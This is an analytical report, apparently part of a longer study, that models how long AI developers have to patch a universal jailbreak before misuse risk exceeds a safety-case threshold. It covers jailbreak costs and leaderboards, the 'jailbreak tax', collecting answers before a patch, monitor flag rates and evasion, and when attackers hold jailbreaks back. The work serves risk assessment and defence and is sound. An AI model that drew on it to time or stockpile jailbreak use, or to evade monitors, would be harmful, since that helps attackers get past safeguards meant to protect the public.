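R(u) = P1 − (P1 − P0) · exp(−(m + k1)u)

The distance to the upper plateau shrinks at a rate of m + k1 = 2.5 per year, so it halves every 101 days. Here m is the rate at which attempts from before the jailbreak end and new ones replace them, and k1 is the rate at which the older attempts still under way catch up.

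The response window W is the time at which R(u) equals the threshold R*:

W = ln[(P1 − P0)/(P1 − R*)] / (m + k1)

With a threshold of one success a year, this is ln(3.802/3)/2.5 = 0.095 years, or about 35 days. With a threshold of two, it is ln(3.802/2)/2.5 = 0.257 years, or about 94 days. (The second figure is close to the three months in the paper's plot, but only by coincidence.)

| Threshold R* (successes a year) | Response window |
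|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 days |
| 0.5 | 12 days |
| 1 | 35 days |
| 2 | 94 days |
| 3 | 195 days |
| 4 or more | Risk never crosses the threshold |

The window grows faster than the threshold because the risk curve flattens as it approaches its upper plateau. A developer with a threshold of 0.25 could deploy under the paper's first policy, since the risk on launch day is 0.198. It would then have two days to deal with a universal jailbreak.

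If the upper plateau is no higher than the threshold, there is no deadline, and the formula is undefined because it involves the logarithm of a negative number or division by zero. The developer would not need safeguards to stay within its limit and could instead argue that the model is too weak to exceed it, which AISI calls an inability safety case. This could easily happen in the running example. Righetti's central figures imply two to three attempts a year, which would put the upper plateau between 0.4 and 0.6 successes a year, below a threshold of one.

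Better safeguards lengthen the window only slightly unless the developer launched close to its limit. With a threshold of one, if the safeguards were perfect until the jailbreak (P0 = 0), the window would be 42 days, only a week longer than with safeguards that let through 0.198 successes a year. The number of attempts matters more. If novices started 40 attempts a year instead of 20, both plateaus would double and the window would shrink from 35 days to 12. This is a problem for developers, who can measure the quality of their safeguards but have to guess how many people are trying.

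A developer also could not tell that risk had crossed the threshold by counting attacks. By day 35, the expected number of successful attacks since the jailbreak is about 0.06, so in most cases nothing visible would have happened. The developer will learn of the crossing only by running the risk model with up-to-date inputs.

### The day on which a success counts

The gradual rise in the running example depends on counting a success on the day the attempt ends, as in the pseudo-code and the derivation. People in the example stop at a constant rate, so an attempt that becomes ready continues for another half a year on average before any harm occurs.

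Suppose instead that the harm occurred as soon as an attempt was ready. On the day of the jailbreak, about 9.9 of the ten attempts in progress are not ready. Each would start to become ready at a rate of 0.5 a year, so annualised risk would jump from 0.198 to 4.95 that day and then settle at 4.0. The two plateaus would be the same as before, but the response window would be zero for either threshold. The jump is a normal feature of this kind of model. *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (2024) notes that a device's failure rate may be discontinuous when the stress changes, and that only the accumulated hazard has to be continuous.

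The truth for a given threat probably lies between the two. A novice may need months to act on what the model has taught them, or may act the same week. The shape of the success curve also matters, and the curve in the running example has no slow start. Suppose instead that novices must complete two stages in sequence, with safeguards again making all the work take 25 times as long and the upper plateau still at 4.0. Few novices have passed the first stage when the jailbreak appears, and risk is only about 0.02 successes a year. Even if harm follows as soon as they finish the second stage, risk jumps only to 0.49 and reaches one success a year after about eight days.

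So windows of zero, eight and 35 days are all compatible with an upper plateau of 4.0 and a threshold of one. The uplift model can't determine which is right, because it averages over whole attempts and doesn't specify when in an attempt the harm occurs. To calculate a window from it, a developer also needs its threat experts to estimate how long novices take to cause harm once they have everything they need from the AI model. The figures below follow the paper's convention.

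### What a patch on day 30 leaves behind

Suppose the threshold is one success a year and the developer patches the jailbreak completely on day 30, so that k returns to 0.02. By then, annualised risk has reached 0.90. The patch is in time, since without it risk would have crossed the threshold five days later.

After the patch, risk falls back towards the lower plateau, following the same equation with the old value of k. The excess over 0.198 shrinks at a rate of m + 0.02 = 2.02 per year, so it halves every 125 days. A year after the patch, risk is still 0.29 successes a year, nearly 50% higher than before the jailbreak.

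Risk falls this slowly because a patch can't take back the answers that novices already have. On day 30, the expected number of ready attempts is 0.45, up from 0.10 before the jailbreak. The novices making these attempts will cause harm when their attempts end. They no longer need the model, so even withdrawing it entirely on day 30 would not stop them.

The jailbreak causes a total of 0.38 more successes than would occur in a deployment where it never appeared. Of these, 0.03 come between the jailbreak and the patch. The other 0.35, more than nine tenths of the total, come after the patch, when the excess starts at 0.706 successes a year and shrinks at a rate of 2.02 per year (0.706/2.02 = 0.35).

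A month with no successes between the jailbreak and the patch is no evidence that the response was fast enough, because the expected number in that month, including those that would have happened anyway, is below 0.05. Most of the damage from a slow response would show up later, when it might be hard to trace to a jailbreak that no longer worked.

### A limit on the rate and a limit on the total

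Annualised risk is a rate, so a developer that promises to keep it below one success a year has made no commitment about the total number of successes. Under the paper's safety case, the developer that patches on day 30 has kept its commitment in full because the rate peaked at 0.90, and the 0.38 extra successes do not count against it.

A developer could instead set a limit on the extra harm it would accept from any one jailbreak. The table shows both quantities for different patch dates in the running example.

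| Day of the patch | Highest annualised risk | Extra successes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 1.48 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 1.95 | 1.10 |

The total grows almost linearly, by about 0.013 successes for each day that the jailbreak works, so the first day of delay adds about as much as the thirtieth. Under a limit on the rate, by contrast, patching on day 7 is no better than patching on day 30, because any patch before day 35 meets the limit.

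A limit on total extra successes can give an earlier or later deadline than a limit on the rate, depending on where the developer sets it. If the developer accepts at most 0.25 extra successes from a jailbreak, it has to patch within about 20 days, well before the rate reaches one. If it accepts 0.5, it has about 40 days, and a rate limit of one gives the earlier deadline.

The two limits differ most when the threshold is above the upper plateau. With a threshold of 4.5 successes a year, the rate limit sets no deadline, so the developer could leave the jailbreak unpatched for as long as the model is in use. But successes would eventually accumulate at about 3.8 a year, so they would exceed any limit on the total sooner or later.

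Clymer and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. In a footnote, they expect developers to respond as quickly as feasible, especially where that is easy or would greatly reduce risk, even if risk is already below the threshold. But this is an expectation about good practice. Their safety case does not depend on it, so a developer could treat the window as time it was free to use and still satisfy every claim in the argument.

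A developer has less time to respond to a second jailbreak if risk is still elevated from the first. The formula for W assumes that risk is at the lower plateau when the jailbreak appears, so in this case the current level of risk replaces P0. Suppose a second universal jailbreak appears 60 days after the patch on day 30. Risk has fallen only to 0.70 by then, and the developer has about 14 days before risk reaches one success a year, compared with 35 the first time. A developer that calculated its window only once, before launch, and took a month over each patch would miss the second deadline by more than two weeks.

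## Which assumptions make the estimated window too long or too short?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and three more behind the simulation. They write that some of the six are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. A conservative error makes the estimated response window too short.

The table changes the running example in one respect at a time. The threshold is one success a year throughout.

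| Change to the running example | Response window |
|---|---|
| None | 35 days |
| New attempts double when the jailbreak appears | 31 days |
| New attempts rise tenfold when the jailbreak appears | 21 days |
| One attempt in ten comes from a skilled person | 22 days |
| The jailbreak also doubles the damage per success | 12 days |
| Every stage of the work goes six times faster | 6 days |
| The jailbroken model gives 40% of the unguarded model's help | 113 days |
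| The jailbreak works on 90% of requests | 196 days |

One doubtful assumption is not in the table. If it is false, the window is still 35 days, but a patch made within that time no longer works.

### More people may try

The simulation assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many attempts start, which probably makes the estimated window too long. AISI expects the number of people trying to evade a model's safeguards to increase during deployment, and news of a working jailbreak could prompt additional attempts.

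An increase in new attempts after the jailbreak appears has only a modest effect on the window, because new attempts need time. If the rate of new attempts doubles from 20 to 40 a year on the day the jailbreak appears, about 1.7 extra attempts will have begun by day 31. These will have been under way for two weeks on average, and a novice who has worked with the unguarded model for two weeks has only a 2% chance of being ready. The extra attempts therefore add about 0.03 ready attempts to the 0.46 expected without them. Nearly all of that 0.46 comes from novices who were already at work when the jailbreak appeared.

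If starts rise to c times their old rate, the extra annualised risk after a short time u is roughly

(c − 1) · a · m · k1 · u²/2

The effect of a surge in newcomers grows with the square of time, because the number of newcomers and each newcomer's chance of being ready both grow in proportion to time. A surge therefore matters little in the first weeks but much more later on. A tenfold rise would eventually take the upper plateau from 4 to 40 successes a year. If a patch stopped the surge on day 30, the total number of extra successes would still be about 0.80 instead of 0.38.

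Growth in attempts *before* the jailbreak shortens the window much more, to 12 days if attempts have doubled well in advance, because the extra people are already at work when the safeguards fail. A developer that estimated the number of attempts at launch and never revised it could miss this growth.

### Collecting the answers before the patch

The uplift model also assumes that a novice has a fixed number of requests to make each day and would gain nothing from making more. The paper's safety case sets this number at three. If the assumption is wrong, someone who learns of a jailbreak can ask every question the same day, save the answers, and work from them for months.

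Suppose everyone in the running example does this on the first day they can. The window is still 35 days, because novices keep working at the speed of the unguarded model, as they would have without a patch. But a patch on day 30 no longer slows down anyone who started before it, so risk still crosses the threshold on day 35 and peaks at about 2.0 successes a year, four and a half months after the patch. The jailbreak causes 2.2 extra successes in total, compared with 0.38 if the patch had worked as planned.

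Even a patch at the end of the first day would only delay the point at which risk would cross the threshold to day 39. The ten novices already at work would have everything they need by the end of that first day, so the patch would affect only people who start later. This is the extreme case, but the patch on day 30 would not keep risk below the threshold if just 28% of novices collected their answers in advance.

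The estimate of risk on launch day also depends on how many answers a novice can use each day. With daily patches and a limit of three useful answers a day, a project with 60 questions would need 20 jailbreaks in succession. A novice who can use all the answers at once needs only one, so evading the safeguards delays the project only once. In the running example, a single delay of ten days barely lowers risk, so the developer would be far over its threshold before any jailbreak became public.

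Clymer and colleagues cite no experiment to support the daily limit, only the argument described earlier that other work takes up the rest of a novice's day. They suggest that a developer could model the number of useful requests in more detail, letting it vary over the course of a project.

A reasonable argument for the limit is that many questions come out of the work itself. For example, someone can't ask why a step failed until they have tried it. Anthropic made a similar judgement when it excluded plans obtained in a single session from its main analysis.

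Red-teaming results give a second, weaker reason to think the estimated window is too short. In Anthropic's public challenge, people needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader to get through the sixth question. A real novice has no grader, and might save a wrong answer and discover the mistake weeks later. However, this difficulty comes from imperfect jailbreaks, while the simulation assumes a universal jailbreak with no loss of quality. Adding a delay for bad answers would contradict that assumption.

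The daily limit seems plausible for troubleshooting, but not for background knowledge and planning, which a person can collect at the start. It may also become less plausible as models improve, since a better model could anticipate more problems and explain in advance how to handle them.

A developer could ask its threat experts to separate the requests that a novice could make on the first day from those that depend on earlier results. A patch can block only the second kind. An experiment could measure how much later access helps by giving one group an AI model for a single day and another group the same model for the whole study. The wet-lab trial described earlier didn't make this comparison. Until someone does, a developer has little basis for assuming that a patch on day 30 does much more than protect against newcomers.

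### Harm that takes days instead of months

If every stage of an attempt goes six times faster, the average attempt lasts one month instead of six. Both plateaus stay the same, because novices succeed six times as fast but also stop in a sixth of the time. The window shrinks in proportion, from 35 days to about six. If a developer took 30 days to respond, risk would by then be 2.9 successes a year, almost three times the developer's threshold. If the average attempt lasted one day, the window would be under five hours.

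The uplift model includes, by assumption, only attempts that take more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem because a developer probably could not update its safeguards in time to stop them.

Cyberattacks are the most obvious candidate. An "N-day" is a publicly known software flaw that many users have not yet patched. Attackers have to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, before users install the fix. Writing exploits used to take scarce experts a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

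In 2026, Anthropic tested how much of this work its model Claude Mythos Preview could do alone. The model used 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser to build eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. Anthropic also gave it 21 flaws in the core of Windows, a harder task because the source code is not public. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, the model produced programs that crashed the system for 18 of them, the first in 31 minutes and all within six hours. It then built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for roughly $2,000 each.

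*Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that defenders could have much less time to get a fix widely installed after a flaw is disclosed. AI developers face similar time pressure, because a jailbreak that works for a single afternoon might give someone enough time to obtain a working exploit, which they would still have after the jailbreak was patched.

The whole attack speeds up less than this one stage. Anthropic notes that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources. If writing exploits took half of an attacker's time and AI reduced that to almost nothing, the window in the running example would shrink from 35 days to about 17. To shrink it to six days, AI would have to remove five sixths of the total time, which means automating most of the other stages too.

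*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine the pieces of an exploit into complete attack chains. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic released the model to selected partners and not to the public.

That decision suggests that a developer facing a threat with no usable window can restrict access before anything goes wrong, because it can't count on doing so in time afterwards. Restricting only the best model solves just part of the problem, though. Help Net Security also reports that several publicly available Claude models developed exploits in the same tests, with lower success rates.

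### When a jailbreak makes the model less useful

The simulation assumes that a jailbroken model is as helpful as one that never had safeguards. If it is less helpful, the estimated window is too short. In the running example, if the jailbroken model speeds up novices only 40% as much as the unguarded one, k1 is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the upper plateau falls from 4.0 to 1.8 successes a year, and the window grows to about 113 days. Below k1 = 0.105, roughly a fifth of the unguarded model's help, risk never reaches one success a year.

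The safeguards report by Anthropic describes a preliminary trial with a real jailbreak, in which 24 people with a background in science or engineering but no experience in biology tried to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They could spend up to 16 hours on it, and people with biosecurity experience graded the plans. The trial had three groups of eight:

- The first had only internet search.
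- The second also had a model with no safeguards.
- The third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them.

The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, with no statistically significant difference. Taken at face value, this jailbreak removed the refusals but gave novices no useful help, so in the running example it would never bring risk to the threshold.

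With only eight people per group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from the jailbreak, so it doesn't show that the jailbreak was useless. The comparison with the unguarded model is more informative because that difference was large enough to show up even in a small trial. Technical problems held up the jailbreak group at first, so Anthropic gave it three days instead of two. The extra day should have helped that group, but the early problems may have hurt it. Anthropic did check that participants could use the tool to get relevant answers. It concluded that this jailbreak badly degraded the model and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

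In its public challenge, answers from successful jailbreaks also scored lower on average than those from an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions. Across all eight, they averaged 4.8 points against 7.0. Some of this gap is due to the rules, because people moved on to the next question once they had a passing score and had no reason to improve their answer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, had found a way to measure the loss without grading dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

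(accuracy before the refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before the refusals

Jailbroken accuracy here counts only questions the model did not refuse. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often. A developer therefore can't infer how useful a jailbreak is from how often it gets past refusals.

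More capable models also lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score when jailbroken, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The strongest attack lowered Opus 4.6's score by just 2% and, unlike most of the 28, also got past the classifiers that Anthropic used in its products.

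Multiple-choice questions may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. Performance fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on those that required recall, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. This might help explain the poor results in Anthropic's trial, where people had to produce an entire plan, but that trial also used an older model and only one jailbreak.

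The table applies these losses to the running example by assuming that novices' progress slows by the same percentage. This is only an illustration, since a test score doesn't measure how fast people work.

| Loss of usefulness | k1 | Response window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 35 days |
| 7.7% (Opus 4.6, average) | 0.46 | 38 days |
| 33.1% (Haiku 4.5, average) | 0.33 | 56 days |
| 40% (Opus 4.6, preliminary test with many steps) | 0.30 | 64 days |
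| 92% (worst case in *The Jailbreak Tax*) | 0.04 | Risk never crosses the threshold |

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. Their evidence suggests that assuming a jailbreak restores the model's full abilities is only slightly too cautious for a strong model and a good attack. A developer that planned on a 113-day window because jailbreaks used to make models much worse would be taking a serious risk.

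### Jailbreaks that cover only part of the work

A jailbreak may leave the model's abilities intact but work on only some requests. In the running example, a request takes 0.2 days without safeguards and 5 days with them. If a jailbreak works on half of all requests, the average is 2.6 days, 13 times as long as without safeguards. Risk then settles at 0.38 successes a year, well below the threshold of one. Risk reaches the threshold only if the jailbreak works on at least about 84% of requests, and at 90% it takes 196 days to do so.

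Gaps in coverage have such a large effect because every blocked request still delays the novice by almost five days. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity likewise gives broader jailbreaks a higher score, partly because they are more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

These long windows assume that a novice has to get past the safeguards for every missing answer. But the novice might find it in a textbook, ask another model, or use a second jailbreak that works where the first fails. Two jailbreaks that each work on 70% of requests would together cover 91% if their failures were unrelated, and 100% if they never failed on the same request. A developer that assessed each jailbreak separately could conclude that neither was urgent. Anthropic's scale lets reviewers raise the rating of jailbreaks that are materially worse in combination.

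A jailbreak also adds nothing if the same help is available elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak behind that directive exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that every model tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated.

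Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is right. In the uplift model, the baseline should be a world that contains every other AI model, because people can turn to those if the developer withdraws its own. A jailbreak that only matches what those models offer adds no uplift, even if it bypasses the safeguards completely.

### Skilled attackers, shared work and greater damage

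One claim in the paper's safety case is that the model could raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The evidence would be experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities. If the claim is wrong, the estimated window is probably too long, because skilled people get further with the same help.

The estimated window is too long if even a few attempts come from people who work faster than novices. If 2 of the 20 attempts a year come from people who make progress five times as fast, both with safeguards and without, the window falls from 35 days to 22. Developers have reason to consider such people, since Anthropic's severity scale reserves its highest capability-gain score for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts.

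The assumption that attempts are independent does not affect the expected number of successes, which is the sum of each attempt's chance of success even if attempts tend to succeed together. But correlation does change how the harm is distributed. An expected 0.38 extra successes could mean a 38% chance of one attack or a 3.8% chance of ten at once, and a developer might reasonably regard the second as worse.

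The window changes if one attempt affects the chances of another. It would be shorter if people shared what they learned, and longer if an attack, whether or not it succeeded, led the police to look harder for others.

Finally, the uplift model assumes AI affects risk only by changing how long it takes to succeed. The cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues also allow AI to change the number of attackers and the damage.

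Greater damage per success would shorten the window most immediately. If, from the first day, a jailbroken model doubled the harm each success caused, the developer would reach its limit at half the usual success rate, after 12 days instead of 35.

Some of these extra effects start slowly. Murray and colleagues also consider targets that nobody would attack without AI. If all 20 attempts a year in the running example began only after the jailbreak, it would have no half-finished projects to speed up, and risk would take 157 days to reach one success a year. A new kind of attack could therefore leave more time than a familiar one, but the developer would have no earlier attempts from which to estimate how many people would try.

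### Choosing a window to plan for

Modest uncertainty about several inputs can make the window very uncertain. The table varies only two of these inputs, halving and doubling each.

| Speed of the work | 10 attempts a year | 20 attempts a year | 40 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 188 days | 69 days | 24 days |
| As in the running example | 94 days | 35 days | 12 days |
| Twice as fast | 47 days | 17 days | 6 days |

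The longest window is about thirty times the shortest. If all nine cases were equally likely, the median would be 35 days, and a developer that took 30 days to respond would be too late in four of the nine. It would have to respond within 12 days to be in time in eight of them.

A developer should therefore plan on a low percentile of W, such as the tenth, rather than the median. A plan based on the median would fail nearly half the time, so it can't support the safety case's claim that risk will stay below the threshold. The average window is also a poor guide, because it is infinite if there is any chance that risk never crosses the threshold, even when all the other possible windows are a few days long.

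The developer can estimate that percentile with the sampling method described earlier, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by calculating W for each draw of the inputs. The developer should not draw the inputs independently if they tend to move together. A more capable model probably attracts more attackers and also speeds up each of them, which gives the six-day result in the corner of the table a probability above one in nine.

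Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A developer can easily be too conservative by accident. If it sets each of five independent inputs so pessimistically that the true value has only a one-in-ten chance of being worse, the chance that all five are that bad is one in 100,000. The resulting window might be a few hours, and a developer that relied on it could withdraw its model over jailbreaks that posed almost no danger.

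It is better to use realistic ranges for the inputs and apply caution once, when choosing the percentile of W. Other people can then see how cautious the developer has been and debate whether a one-in-ten chance of responding too late is acceptable.

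## How soon does a developer learn of a jailbreak, and how is its severity judged?

A response window opens as soon as someone can use the jailbreak, so the developer loses any time it spends unaware. In the running example, with a threshold of one success a year and a window of 35 days, a developer that needs 30 days to correct a deployment has five days to discover the jailbreak.

A developer that has five days to notice a jailbreak must meet that limit nearly every time. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five days, the developer takes longer than five days in 37% of cases. To notice within five days in 90% of cases, it would need a mean of about two days.

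The simulation gives every novice the jailbreak on the first day, but in practice a jailbreak may start with one person and spread slowly or not at all. If only half of novices ever get it, the window in the running example grows from 35 days to 80. If fewer than about a fifth get it, risk never reaches one success a year. If news of it reaches all novices at an even rate over 60 days, the window is about 66 days, counted from when the first person had it.

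A jailbreak posted on a public forum leaves the developer the least time to respond, but it is easier to notice than a secret one because the developer can find it the same way as everyone else.

### Four ways to find out

A developer can learn of a jailbreak from its own red team, from monitoring how people use the model, from forums and markets where people share jailbreaks, or from an outsider who reports it.

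A red team can find a jailbreak before anyone misuses it, but it may not find the one that attackers have. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from Gleave's organisation, reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). A red team that found ten of these at random would have about a 2% chance of finding any particular one. The chance of a useful warning is higher, because many of the 448 recombine the same techniques.

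Monitoring detects use directly. In the running example, about ten novices are active at any time and each makes 5 hazardous requests a day, so a public jailbreak would produce about 50 a day. If a monitor flagged 5% of them, as Redwood Research assumed, the developer would get two or three genuine flags a day. If the jailbreak also evaded the monitor, so that only one request in a thousand was flagged, the first flag would take 20 days on average, or 200 days if there were only one user.

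Someone also has to recognise which flags are genuine. Suppose the model handles 100 million requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000. The two or three genuine flags then arrive among a thousand false ones. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, but offline monitoring works after the fact, so it gives an early warning only if someone reviews the flags quickly.

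Watching forums takes little effort. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the tests that produced the 448 jailbreaks, anyone could find the building blocks of some of them with about fifteen minutes of searching on Google. A developer can run the same search, though it may not act on what it finds. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek had missed the jailbreak or had seen it and done nothing, but the effect on risk is the same either way.

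Outsiders can't easily check how quickly developers detect jailbreaks or respond to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements hide response times, and they want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model. A developer could measure its own detection lag now by searching its old logs for the first use of a known jailbreak and comparing that date with the day it learned of the jailbreak. The result would be a lower bound, since the logs may not go back far enough and the search may miss early variants.

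### Reports that go unanswered

Outside reports ought to be the easiest way for a developer to learn of a jailbreak, because the finder does the work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most developers have made reporting difficult, and write that as of August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some programmes are open for only one or two months, so they bring in no reports for the rest of the year.

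Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. SpaceXAI's bounty rules direct people with model issues to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of guidance on building a chemical weapon. He had received only an automated reply when he and Gleave published their article about ten months later. The company may have fixed the problem without writing back, but a finder who hears nothing cannot know that and may decide to publish.

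Google says it does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. One is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers, which gives no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, which carries a warning that filling it in does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

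They also dispute that fixes need long-term effort, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if Google were right about how long a fix takes, its argument would fail. A developer that needs months to repair a flaw has more reason to learn of it on the first day, because it may have to restrict access until the repair is done.

Developers may also stay silent to limit their legal liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. Leaving an email unanswered creates less of a record than sending a dated acknowledgement with a severity rating. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that any developer has acted on this motive.

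Non-disclosure agreements can cause another delay when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a researcher who reports it to one developer may not be clearly free to tell the next. The first developer patches its model while the second, unaware of the jailbreak, uses up part of its response window. In the uplift model, the first patch achieves less than it otherwise would, because novices can switch to the model that is still vulnerable.

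Anthropic set up a more open arrangement for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the government intervened. Anyone can submit a jailbreak through the reporting platform HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. They may also report it to other affected companies, and may publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for biological and chemical jailbreaks, and observe that Anthropic's openness seems to depend more on outside pressure than on the severity of the risk.

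For the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and government at once. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but its success depends on developers choosing to take part. Notifying all developers at once would remove the delay between the first developer learning of a jailbreak and the second, though it would not shorten the time before anyone finds the jailbreak.

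Both men have a stake in the subject, since FAR.AI tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper submitted the report that was ignored. However, much of their argument relies on published programme rules, which anyone can check.

### How hard jailbreaks are to find

A jailbreak that an expert can find in ten minutes will probably be circulating within days of launch, while one that takes months to find may never reach a novice. The effort needed to find jailbreaks therefore affects how often response windows open and how long a jailbreak that one person has reported in confidence is likely to stay secret.

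In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) measured the effort of jailbreaking a model by how long it took his team at AISI. He called this a pretty rough metric. The times varied widely, as the table shows.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on one model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
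| The latest models of different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the 40-fold difference mentioned earlier. It partly compares two kinds of work, because the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, but had to search for hours to find an attack that worked on the newer one. This is still progress, since a developer's model should at least resist attacks that everyone knows.

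The team had broken every model it tried. Davies attributed the improvement to companies' investment in defenses such as classifiers, not to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public attack competition, a benchmark of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. A developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

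Seven hours is also only one working day. Davies' team had two years of practice, so most people would need longer. But many people attack a popular model at once.

In July 2026, FAR.AI automatically combined more than 60 public jailbreak techniques and ran the combinations against four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It measured effort as the amount, in dollars, that an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

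| Model | Jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 attacks guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 ($24 for cyber alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Combinations guided by expertise worked far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the guided combinations worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%.

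The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound, because FAR.AI never found a jailbreak for them whose cost it could calculate. It is less than half the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice to spend, but this comparison overstates the danger because a novice would first have to build the tools. FAR.AI also warns that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

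A developer that scores zero on a test like this one should still plan for a universal jailbreak. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the results, Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. A harder one would adapt each attack to the model's last refusal. Days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

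On the other hand, a jailbreak that barely meets FAR.AI's definition is weaker than the one in the simulation. In the running example, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests never raises the risk to one success a year. A developer would need to know how many of the 448 jailbreaks worked on nearly 100% of requests.

The more recent figures, from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, instead give the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Attempts are not independent, though, because attackers learn from failures, and iAfrica's *New Independent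 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's finding that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. One success is also far from a universal jailbreak, so the November figures can't show whether universal jailbreaks have become harder to find since July.

### Jailbreaks that attackers hold back

All of these tests use attacks that somebody was willing to reveal. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay built around a small mathematical model, argues that the strongest attacks may be missing. An attacker who uses a jailbreak risks exposing it, and the same jailbreak may be worth more later if a more capable model comes out.

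Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The essay assumes that the chance the jailbreak still works halves every h months, for example because the developer patches it or because it fails on newer models. It also assumes that the value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting, compared with using the jailbreak at once, is then

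U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls with time and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

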